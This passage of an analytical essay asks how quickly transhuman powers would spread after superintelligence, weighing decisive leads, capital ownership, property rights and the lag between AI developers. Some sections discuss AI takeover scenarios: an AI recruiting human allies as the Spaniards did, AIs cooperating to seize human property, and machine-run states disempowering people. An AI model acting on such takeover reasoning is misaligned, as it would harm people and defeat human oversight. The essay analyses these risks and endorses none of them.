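Small groups have occasionally beaten much larger ones. A participant in the same discussion cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from disease, hostages and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too.

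I think the allies matter more than that exchange suggests.

A party that needs allies has to offer them something, perhaps including longer lives, and it has to bargain with them rather than decide alone for as long as it needs them. Afterwards, the allies may lose what they gained. According to one participant, the Spaniards' allies wrongly assumed that they would keep their advantages, although the Tlaxcalans, who fought alongside Cortés, did keep some privileges under Spanish rule.

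A party can also have a large lead and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. (The reading group disagreed about whether the few bombs available would have been enough.) Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that hold people back in such a position would not apply to an AI. People are wary, for example, of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. But if people give the AI its orders, their caution still matters. A cautious group could lose its lead while arguing about what to do, and transhuman powers would then spread without anyone planning it.

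### Refusing to share and stopping everyone else

If one group has a decisive lead and is willing to use it, it can easily keep its own treatments to itself. To deny everyone else transhuman powers, it must also stop other people from developing their own treatments, which takes surveillance and force for as long as it wants to keep those powers from them.

Some powers may have spread before the group gets its lead. Bostrom writes in the FAQ that once many people share a technology, it is extremely hard to stop it from spreading further. If ordinary research produced a rejuvenation drug five years before the first superintelligence, many countries would already have factories, recipes and patients when the new ruler took control.

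A strong enough ruler could suppress all that, but might have little reason to. Bostrom expects whoever holds a decisive lead to block others, especially in technologies essential to its own security. Those would include rival superintelligences but not a cure for arthritis. In the reading group on *Superintelligence 7*, Sebastian Hagen described a singleton that would prevent existential catastrophes and otherwise let human development continue normally. Under such a ruler, companies might sell rejuvenation at falling prices, much as Kurzweil expects.

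The premises therefore imply only that slow diffusion would need the ruler's permission, which is a weaker conclusion than the commenter's claim that it would have to be by design. A ruler can permit something without planning it. If the ruler ignores the market for youth, prices and incomes determine the pace of diffusion, although the ruler can still step in at any time.

The conclusion also fails if the AI has limits on whom it obeys. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Under such limits, a president or chief executive could use the world's most powerful AI every day and still be unable to make it shut down foreign laboratories. But someone has to write the limits and decide what they mean in unclear cases, and badly written limits could let their author become the ruler. Forethought warns against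 training an AI to follow whatever the person who wrote its rules intended, since that person might have intentions that no other reader could detect.

### Changing the outsiders, and becoming the machine

The commenter's claim about force is an objection to the clique's waiting period. If the clique wants outsiders to be wiser or more loyal before they get the new powers, it could alter their personalities, and the commenter thought robots could do this in less than a day. If each treatment took three hours, treating eight billion people in a day would require a billion robots. Starting with one robot, it would take 30 hours to reach a billion if the number doubled every hour. So a day looks optimistic even with extraordinary machines, but the objection would still hold if the process took a few weeks.

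A more serious problem for the claim is that force cannot produce everything a group might want. Altering people's minds might make them obedient or competent. But if the group is waiting for people to agree freely, or to find out whether they can be trusted as they are, altering them would make that impossible. A slow release of this kind therefore requires a group that objects to rewriting other people's minds. Most people would probably object, though people who have just seized power may not be typical.

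Bostrom's writing gives some support to the claim that the group would merge with its machine. The Bostrom FAQ considers someone who sets out to become a being capable of taking over the planet. One of his examples of a singleton is a "transcending upload", an uploaded human mind that becomes superintelligent through enhancement and achieves world domination. Bostrom presents these as possibilities, while the commenter thought the clique was very unlikely to remain separate from its machine.

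Rivalry within the group is a reason to take the commenter seriously. Suppose eleven people control the machine together. The first to become superintelligent could perhaps overrule the other ten, so each has a reason to go first, or at least to fear that someone else will. The group would then have to work out how to spread the power among its own members before sharing any of it with outsiders. The eleven could agree to become superintelligent together or not at all, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement against any one of them.

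Merging would also make it harder to predict what happens from the group's original plan. Someone who sincerely means to share might lose that intention after becoming something far larger, or might become more generous. The commenter found it unclear what happens to a human will without human limits, and nobody has evidence about this. Thirty years into a slow release, the being in charge might have little in common with the people who planned the release.

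### A choice can be likely

Even if gradual diffusion could happen only by the ruler's choice, it might still be probable. Most teenagers can learn to drive only if their parents agree, and plenty of them learn to drive. The overall probability of gradual diffusion depends on how likely a decisive lead is and on what happens with and without one:

P(diffusion) = P(lead) × P(diffusion given a lead) + P(no lead) × P(diffusion given no lead)

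Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that someone gains a decisive lead, and a 70% chance of gradual diffusion if no one does. If the holder of a lead would have a 20% chance of allowing gradual diffusion, the overall probability of it is 45%. If that chance is 90%, the overall probability is 80%. The by-design argument gives no reason to prefer either figure, because it concerns who would decide, not what they would decide.

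The deciding party could also be the voters of a democratic world republic, who might choose a gradual release for ordinary reasons such as cost or safety testing. Bostrom also suggested that a singleton created before anyone had a decisive lead could share the benefits more fairly than one the winner created afterwards. People who don't yet know who will win have a reason to protect the losers, and Forethought makes a similar point about why even powerful leaders should want safeguards against coups.

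A ruler who wanted everyone to be young might also provide the treatment faster than any market would. In the earlier example, a household with $1,000 waited about thirteen years for the price to fall from $10 million. If the ruler could make doses for almost nothing and gave them away, the household would wait only as long as it took to make and deliver them. Any much longer delay would be the ruler's decision.

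## The case that ownership of capital would fix the order of access

The third answer applies if nobody gains a decisive lead, or if whoever gains one leaves markets and property alone. Falling prices would then help only households with money to spend, and most households live on wages, which could disappear if machines did all the work.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that unless governments tax capital heavily, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when machines replace labour, or to their heirs.

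### Why wages have held inequality back

The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have needed each other. A courier firm with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth van and hardly anything from its thirtieth. As the owners add vans, they earn less on each one, and the drivers, now scarcer than vans, can ask for higher pay. So when the rich accumulate capital, they push wages up and their own returns down.

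Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative prices change. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Suppose capital receives a third of all income and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 5%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 61%. The formula holds technology fixed. In practice, inventions that made workers more productive have kept capital's share between about 20% and 40%. A review that Trammell and Patel cite covers 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and finds robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour.

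AI and robots could reduce capital's need for workers, since a van that drives and repairs itself doesn't need a driver. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute. People might still work then, perhaps for high wages. But extra capital would no longer need extra workers to be productive, so capital's share of income would approach 100%.

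Work also lets people without money overtake people who have it. Investors put about $1.75 billion into the video service Quibi, which closed in 2020 after eight months, while teenagers with phones drew far larger audiences on TikTok. If AI surpassed the best human designers, writers and managers, an investor could run as many copies of it as the available computers allowed. Investors could then buy talent directly, and being talented would no longer make a poor person rich.

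### Who would start with the capital

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from property and every kind of property earned the same rate of return, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now.

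But some kinds of property would probably gain more than others. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house can't do much to help make robots. Company shares should gain much more, and the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1%. The fastest-growing firms are often private, so most people can't invest in them.

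Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich saved at a higher rate and earned higher returns, inequality would keep rising.

Poor countries would have a similar problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import machines and techniques and employ underused workers more productively. Once machines need no workers, this advantage disappears, and income per person in each country stays roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, so oil and minerals would not make up for the loss. The studies of technology diffusion by Comin and others cover two centuries in which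 poor countries had labour to sell, so they are a poor guide to what would happen once machines need no workers.

### Patient investors

*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) described a similar mechanism a decade earlier. In its simple model, whoever controls resources today controls what those resources produce tomorrow. If everyone reinvested everything, the economy would grow and nobody's share would change. Because some people spend, the patient investors' share rises until they hold almost everything, and then the distribution hardly changes.

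Suppose all capital earns 30% a year, patient investors reinvest the whole return, and everyone else spends a third of it, so their capital grows by 20% a year. If the two groups start with equal amounts, the patient group owns about 92% of the total after thirty years. If the patient group starts with 1%, its share reaches half after about 57 years.

The order of wealth is therefore less fixed than this section's title suggests, because a patient saver can overtake a richer person who spends heavily. But a poor person may have to spend all their investment returns on food and rent.

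Christiano gave four reasons why the real economy does not behave like his model. He thought machine intelligence could reverse all of them.

| What limits a fortune today | What could change with machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| Most income goes to workers, so 1% of the world's capital earns only about 0.3% of world output | Someone with 1% of the capital also owns about 1% of the machines that do the work |
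| Each generation forms its own values | Owners can choose the values of the machines that come after them |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines that share an owner's values may win political representation and resist this |
| Owners die and leave their money to managers who want something slightly different | A machine manager can share its owner's values exactly and last indefinitely |

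The third reversal looks the weakest, since it depends on states giving machines a political voice. Christiano called the argument as a whole plausible but very far from certain. The fourth reversal could happen even without machine managers if rejuvenation worked. Many fortunes have broken up because heirs squandered them, and an owner who never died would not leave a fortune to heirs. Rejuvenation, the transhuman power that is easiest to share, could therefore help make unequal ownership permanent.

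Luck matters as well as patience. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to end up with people who follow something close to the Kelly rule, a formula for taking enough risk to grow quickly without being ruined. If a Kelly investor can repeatedly make an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, they stake 20% of their wealth each time. Someone who always stakes everything eventually loses it all and can't start again in an economy without wages.

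### Two owners and one treatment

Suppose A owns 1,000 units of capital, B owns 1 and C owns nothing. Capital grows by 30% a year, and a rejuvenation treatment costs 100 units. A can buy it immediately. B can afford it after about 17.6 years, when 1.3ᵗ reaches 100, but C can never afford it because C has no capital to grow.

If we ignore what A paid for the treatment, A owns a thousand times as much as B throughout those 17.6 years. B has become a hundred times richer without gaining on A. Access can therefore spread gradually while inequality remains permanent.

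B's wait depends as much on the price as on the growth of B's capital. If capital grows at rate g and the price changes at rate p, the wait is ln(starting price ÷ starting capital) ÷ ln((1+g) ÷ (1+p)).

| Price of the treatment | When B can buy it | When C can buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | after 4.8 years | never |
| Stays at 100 | after 17.6 years | never |
| Rises 10% a year | after 27.6 years | never |
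| Rises 30% a year | never | never |

These figures understate B's wait in two ways. First, B has to spend everything on the treatment, and would need to wait another 2.6 years to have 100 units left over. Second, B has to cover living costs in the meantime. A can live very well on a tiny fraction of A's return, but if living costs take 25 of B's 30 percentage points of growth, B waits about 94 years at a constant price, and most people would die first.

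The price of a transhuman power could rise along with everyone's wealth if its supply stayed fixed. Trammell (2026), *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, lists goods that might behave this way. Some are scarce, such as natural beaches and cleared flight paths for private jets. Others, such as legal services and cybersecurity, are positional goods. Rejuvenation probably belongs to neither group, but an enlarged mind used against other enlarged minds is closer to legal services, and B might never be able to afford the best one.

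People in the technology industry call C's position the "permanent underclass", and some people see the prospect as a reason to get rich before it is too late. Trammell and Patel similarly advise readers who care about their relative place to accumulate capital early, get into private AI firms and take unusual risks, although most who do so will go bust. This can help an individual, but not everyone can increase their share of the total at once.

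Others think that C has less to fear. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that modest generosity from the very rich would be enough to make everyone else comfortable. In *Dos Capital*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies. But he worries that great wealth turns into power over people who have less, and that this power may then determine whether they can keep what they have.

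### Would people still pay for people?

A small income would completely change C's prospects. If C saved a tenth of a unit each year and invested it at 30%, C could afford the 100-unit treatment after just under 22 years, only about four years later than B. The strongest economic objection to the third answer is therefore that people would keep earning wages.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made this objection in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. In 1810, 81% of the American population worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1% did. Machines replaced almost all of them, food became cheap, and people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have described. Thompson expects new kinds of jobs to appear again because people want things from other people. They prefer human lovers and human podcasters, and he thinks plentiful AI art will make human art more valuable.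 The argument that inequality would still hurt in a world of plenty assumes that people will envy the owners of robots. Thompson finds it inconsistent to assume this envy while ignoring the human desires that would create jobs.

There is some evidence for such a preference. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, observes that live music is everywhere after 130 years of recorded music, and that people pay for mediocre performers as well as stars. The economist Alex Imas has run experiments in which people bid real money for an art print. He told Patel in June 2026 that people paid much more for a unique print when a person had made it than when an AI had. When he told bidders that there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot and the price of the AI print did not change.

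Imas's *What will be scarce?* bases a forecast on this preference. As people get richer, they will want fewer extra commodities and more relationships, status and exclusivity, so spending will shift towards goods whose value depends on human involvement. Imas thinks people could meet this demand in existing jobs, without all becoming performers. A doctor might leave the forms and the diagnosis to machines and be paid for delivering the news and comforting the patient.

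Trammell builds a model in which the objection succeeds. A consumer in this model can get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from goods that people provide. The number of machines can grow without limit, while the number of people cannot. Once the consumer has nearly all the satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide, doubling the supply of those goods is worth less than a little more human company. Labour's share of income then rises towards 100%.

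He nevertheless thinks that labour's share will probably fall towards zero, mainly because machines will keep making new things for people to want. In his conversation with Imas and Patel, Trammell imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia who knew that automation was coming. The economist might have assumed that people can use only so many horses, yurts and pots of yogurt, and predicted that they would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. In the United States today, wages in all of arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP.

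Time is another obstacle. A concert takes an evening, and people might skip even a free concert if machines offer something far better to do that evening.

Imas says economists lack the data to settle the question, because nobody has systematically measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved in each kind of work. But access to rejuvenation depends less on labour's share than on a typical person's wage. Trammell expects the share to fall but leaves open whether wages would rise in absolute terms. If output grew a hundredfold and labour's share dropped from 60% to 3%, total wages would still be five times what they are now. That would help C only if wages went to many people, not just a few celebrated performers, and if the things C needed to live on didn't become more expensive.

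### The labour share and the tax

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero even if machines replaced workers easily. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he describes two ways this could happen. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people at every task, or people still earn something but capital grows without end, until wages are a vanishing part of total income.

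Capital grows without end only if one more machine is always worth building. Savers want perhaps 3% a year for waiting, and an owner also has to recover what the machine loses in value. For advanced AI hardware, that loss might be 30% a year, because rapid progress makes older machines obsolete. To keep capital growing, a new machine would then have to earn more than 33% a year, no matter how many already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70% or 80%.

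This shows that the extreme outcome isn't automatic, but much depends on how fast machines can reproduce. A robot factory that built an equal factory every year would earn about 100% a year and easily clear Albrecht's hurdle, but one that took five years would not. Even if capital's share of income stopped at 80%, that would by his own account be a transformation, with people who live on wages depending on a fifth of all income.

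Trammell and Patel call a global, strongly progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht's second criticism is that workers would pay for this tax. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 50% tax means capital has to earn 8% before tax. Savers build less capital until it is scarce enough to earn that much, and workers with fewer machines earn lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their capital instead of investing it.

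The criticism is strongest during the transition, when most people still live on wages. Once wages hardly matter, a tax can't lower them much, and its main drawback is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. In a note added to their essay, they also discuss an alternative, a flat tax on spending with the revenue shared equally among everyone. This would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. Ownership would keep concentrating, but C would have an income.

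C may need only an income to get access to a treatment. Mowshowitz points out that the economy in this scenario would be so large that a very small tax could support every living person in great comfort. Wealth funds that pay everyone a dividend would have a similar effect. It is less clear whether C could make anyone pay. Trammell and Patel expect capital to move more easily once it no longer needs skilled workers nearby. If capital earned 5% a year, investors who put all their new investment into a country with lower taxes would need about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the country they were leaving. At 100%, they would need a year or less.

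### Would the owners keep their property?

The argument so far assumes that shares owned before the singularity would still be worth something afterwards. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts this, even if the transition is peaceful and the law holds. He compares human owners to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats became minor players in most industrial countries within one or two centuries, even though they had started out owning most of the capital and dominating politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment.

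Millidge thinks they failed partly because the valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories, mines and railways. Buying a small piece of everything would have been difficult, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily buy into, and some of those firms needed little outside money. He expects the same difficulty with AI. Machines that run companies would know more than their human shareholders, find the best opportunities first and, if they could own property, keep some of the gains. Even now, managers often have more practical control than shareholders.

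The original owners' share of wealth can shrink greatly over time even if only a little of the new wealth goes to others. If the owners and their investments capture 99% of the new wealth in each round of growth, their share halves in about 69 rounds. If they capture 50%, which Millidge thinks is probably more than incumbents manage today, their share falls below 1% after seven rounds.

This would end human dominance of the economy without necessarily making anyone poor. The Grosvenor family, for example, no longer helps to run an empire but still owns a good part of Mayfair. In the earlier example, suppose a tenth of B's share of the economy passes to machines every year, so that B's capital grows by 17% a year instead of 30%. B can still buy the treatment after about 29 years, when B's share is less than a twentieth of what it was. Millidge expects people to live much better during the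 transition while they lose relative power.

Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection, that Trammell and Patel rely on unstated premises, including that humans stay in control and remain the main owners of capital, and that everyone respects private property forever and at any scale. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares holding a legal title against a superintelligence to waving a card at the sea that says "I OWN YOU" in crayon. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, adds that property rights have not been robust to changes of this size in the past.

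Habryka's view has some historical support. Philip IV of France was deeply in debt to the Knights Templar, and in 1307 he needed only ordinary soldiers to arrest them and seize their property. Mowshowitz expects that AIs with property rights could likewise cooperate to take human property while respecting one another's. Property has survived some great upheavals, but usually because a state or an army was willing to protect it.

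The third answer therefore requires somebody strong enough to make superintelligences honour old titles to property. A single government or company with that strength could also cancel the titles, and it would then decide who gets the powers, as the second answer claims. Wealth would constrain the order of access only if several parties were strong enough to protect property and none could safely ignore the others.

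Governments may also become less reliable protectors. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part. That need weakens as AI takes over work, decisions and the making of culture. Even if no AI rebels, firms and governments that rely less on people may do better than those that rely on them more, and people gradually lose the ability to correct the result.

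In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit raises objections about democracy in particular. Like Forethought, he expects states to stop depending on human officials and soldiers. He thinks this would happen at about the same time as labour's share of income fell and revolts became harder, which would leave little to make states respect elections. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some power because they could still do damage, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit answers that viruses would threaten people much more than they would threaten a state that runs on machines, and that the danger would give such a state a reason to want fewer people around.

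On this view, the rich would also lose control, but they would lose it, or notice the loss, later than others. An owner's wealth depends on courts, managers and police as much as a worker's vote does. If machines filled all those positions, A's 1,000 units might protect A no better than B's single unit protected B.

What people could buy before they lost control would then depend on timing. Millidge expects the transition to take many decades, perhaps centuries, which would give B time to afford rejuvenation even at the slower rate. If one treatment lasted for life, B would keep the benefits after losing the property. An enlarged mind that ran on rented computers would last only until the owner stopped renting them out.

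## How long a lead the first group would have

The second answer requires one party to be far ahead of everyone else, while the third works best if nobody is. In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which situation was more likely. Hanson expected knowledge to leak and followers to keep up. Yudkowsky thought a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. They had almost no data on AI. There is much more now, but nearly all of it comes from a period in which people still direct the research.

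### Hanson's shrinking advantage

Hanson distrusted detailed stories about how an AI might take over, because small errors pile up in them. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he instead looked at how similar cases turned out, which psychologists call taking the outside view. He used four occasions when growth suddenly became much faster: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If a fifth speedup followed the pattern, the change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to every month.

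Hanson claimed that early adopters had gained less each time, partly because information spread more easily. People can copy a neighbour's crops or machines, but species can't copy one another's brains, so a better brain spreads only when its owners' descendants displace everyone else. Economies have also come to depend on one another. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. Hanson also observed that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so an advantage has fewer chances to compound. He admitted that this last reason depends on the length of a generation, and an AI might copy itself in minutes.

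Hanson therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world. But four cases is a small sample, and the British case is less reassuring from India's perspective, because Western Europe's advantage over outsiders was large enough for a few countries to rule much of the world for generations.

The argument also depends on the first group's lead getting shorter as growth gets faster. Suppose the economy doubles every month and the first group is four months ahead. That puts it four doublings ahead, so it is 16 times as large as it would be without the lead. If the economy doubles every week, four months is about 17 doublings, and the group is more than 100,000 times as large. But if the lead always lasts a quarter of a doubling time, the first group is only 19% ahead, however fast the economy grows. Hanson's history suggests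 the lead might shrink this way, but doesn't show that it must.

One reader of his post objected that an AI whose code stays on its owner's server would be much harder to copy than a crop or a machine.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length later that year, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI that rapidly improves itself.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

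The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built early versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s. Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his skilled team worked on that principle for years. But it never came close to displacing anyone, and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

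He then listed conditions that make the best competitor much better than the rest. A winner pulls further ahead if earlier wins help it win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. Its lead is smaller if its rivals can learn what it is doing, share its technical standards or sell it things it needs. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

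Engelbart's tools made his programmers somewhat more productive, but the programmers still did the thinking, and nobody could upgrade them. An AI that does the research can improve itself. Yudkowsky also thought farming was too low a standard for comparison. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

They disagreed about how much of a project's progress has to come from outside it. If an AI project needs chips, data, customers and thousands of other people's discoveries, it can't grow much faster than the economy that supplies them. If many AI researchers can replace most of that, the project can grow much faster than its suppliers and rivals.

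### Grace on sudden jumps

Katja Grace, who later led the online reading group on Bostrom's book, doubted that any project would get such a head start. She argued that to overtake everyone, a group must either make one huge jump or grow slightly faster than the rest of the world for a very long time. A group is extremely unlikely to sustain faster growth by luck, so it would need an innovation that nobody else could match, which is also a huge jump. No human invention has given one group that kind of permanent lead.

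A project that hides its work to protect its lead also gives up some of the growth that might have extended that lead, because software improves when many people use it. Grace imagined someone predicting that the inventor of writing would accumulate all the world's knowledge and rule everybody, but an inventor who kept writing secret would have had only his own notes to read, and would soon have known less than people who shared a script.

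Grace also argued that human-level AI might not arrive in a single step, even though it would be an enormous advance on the software of her time. If it came gradually, other groups would be working on similar systems, and weaker self-improving AIs would already have sped up the whole field. She accepted that none of this would matter if a project took only a few days to become as productive as the rest of the world combined, but she had seen no good evidence that it would.

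Her objection about secrecy applies less to a company that can sell an AI without revealing how it works, because the company still learns from millions of users. It can also test the AI on its own research, and may learn more from that than from its customers.

### How far behind the followers are now

AI has so far developed more as Hanson and Grace expected. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's model first and OpenAI's second, with Google's close behind, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

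Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Fable led by three points on software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, when its growth rate nearly doubled. At that rate, the two-point overall gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

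Open-weight models are further behind. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that these models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous because it counts a model as caught up when random error could plausibly explain the remaining difference. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

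*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and brought the comparison up to 3 December 2026. On that date, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag also depends on the date. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights in early November, and it grew by a day every day after that.

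Other tests show longer lags:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 2026 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |

The furniture figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and Edwards and Emberson think those who publish their weights may tune more aggressively. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some private testers may have run the open-weight models through services that made them perform worse.

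Estimates of the lag can differ widely even for a single model. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in July 2024. On a test of unusual machine-learning problems, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that the same model took more than a year to match GPT-4. "A few months" is a reasonable summary of the current lag, but the estimates vary too much to tell whether it is three months or eight.

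### Computing power

A group trying to catch up can copy the leader's ideas, but it still needs its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a few American companies buy a large part of them. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch estimated that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%.

This concentration has not yet given the owners of the most chips a long lead. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used about 86 times as much computation to train Grok 4 (a figure Epoch labels speculative) as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5 half a year later, and both models scored about 148 on the index. Later developers need less computation because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation needed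 to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of about three each year.

Chips would matter more once AI did most of the research. Today a company with ten times as many chips as its rival can run more experiments, but it doesn't have ten times as many good scientists. If the scientists were programs, it could run ten times as many of them. A rival that stole the program could still run only a tenth as many copies. Chip factories take years to build, so a lead in computing power could outlast a lead in ideas.

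### What the laboratories have not released

The lags above compare published models, or models that customers can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, an open-weight developer that appears to be three months behind is six months behind. The open-weight developer may also have a better model in private, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than it appears.

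In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes two forms of one underlying model. Everyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. Anthropic also has a newer model that it uses internally. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, saw an early version of Mythos that was better at AI research than the version customers got. He thinks the internal and released models are reasonably close in ability. That is reassuring for now, but outsiders know it only because Anthropic let METR see the early version.

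An internal lead matters most when the model is good at building its successor. A company could then release models that matched its rivals' products while its private models improved much faster.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will eventually produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, though progress will be slower in fields that rely on long experiments, such as drug development. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster, because developers are adding computing power and using it more efficiently. This growth has little effect while AI contributes little to research, but once AI's contribution rivals that of people, total research effort will grow at close to the AI's rate.

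Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If research were a series of equally long tasks, each starting when the last one ended, and Claude did 26% of them instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before. Research would then go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude may also help with the remaining tasks, which would make the gain larger.

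Mowshowitz reports that METR estimates AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps as much as three times. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its progress. Both claims can be true, since 1.9 is less than 2, but Mowshowitz argues that, given METR's range, Anthropic has no grounds for confidence that the speedup is less than double. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, he also reports that OpenAI has classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement, based on tests such as finding the cause of failed experiments and cutting the time it takes to train a small language model.

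Doing well on tests is still different from doing a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A speed-up of 1.9 also doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, which would require each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Suppose AI's ability doubles in the first year. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the first ten take about four and a half years and the next ten take less than seven months. If each doubling takes 25% longer because the easy discoveries have gone, the first ten take about 33 years. Both paths would begin with AI helping its makers. The difference depends on whether that help grows faster than the problems get harder, and the published figures cover too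 short a period to settle this.

### What four months would mean at ten times the speed

A fixed time lag between AI developers becomes a larger gap when progress speeds up, as it does between rich and poor buyers of the same technology. Epoch's index is rising 15 points a year, so a developer four months behind the leader is 5 points behind. If both developers moved ten times as fast and stayed four months apart, the gap would be 50 points.

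GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126 on the index, 40 points below GPT-6 Astra. So a lag that now separates two fairly similar products would separate systems that are further apart than GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out three and a half years apart.

| Pace of progress | Gap if the follower stays 4 months behind | Lag if the follower stays 5 points behind |
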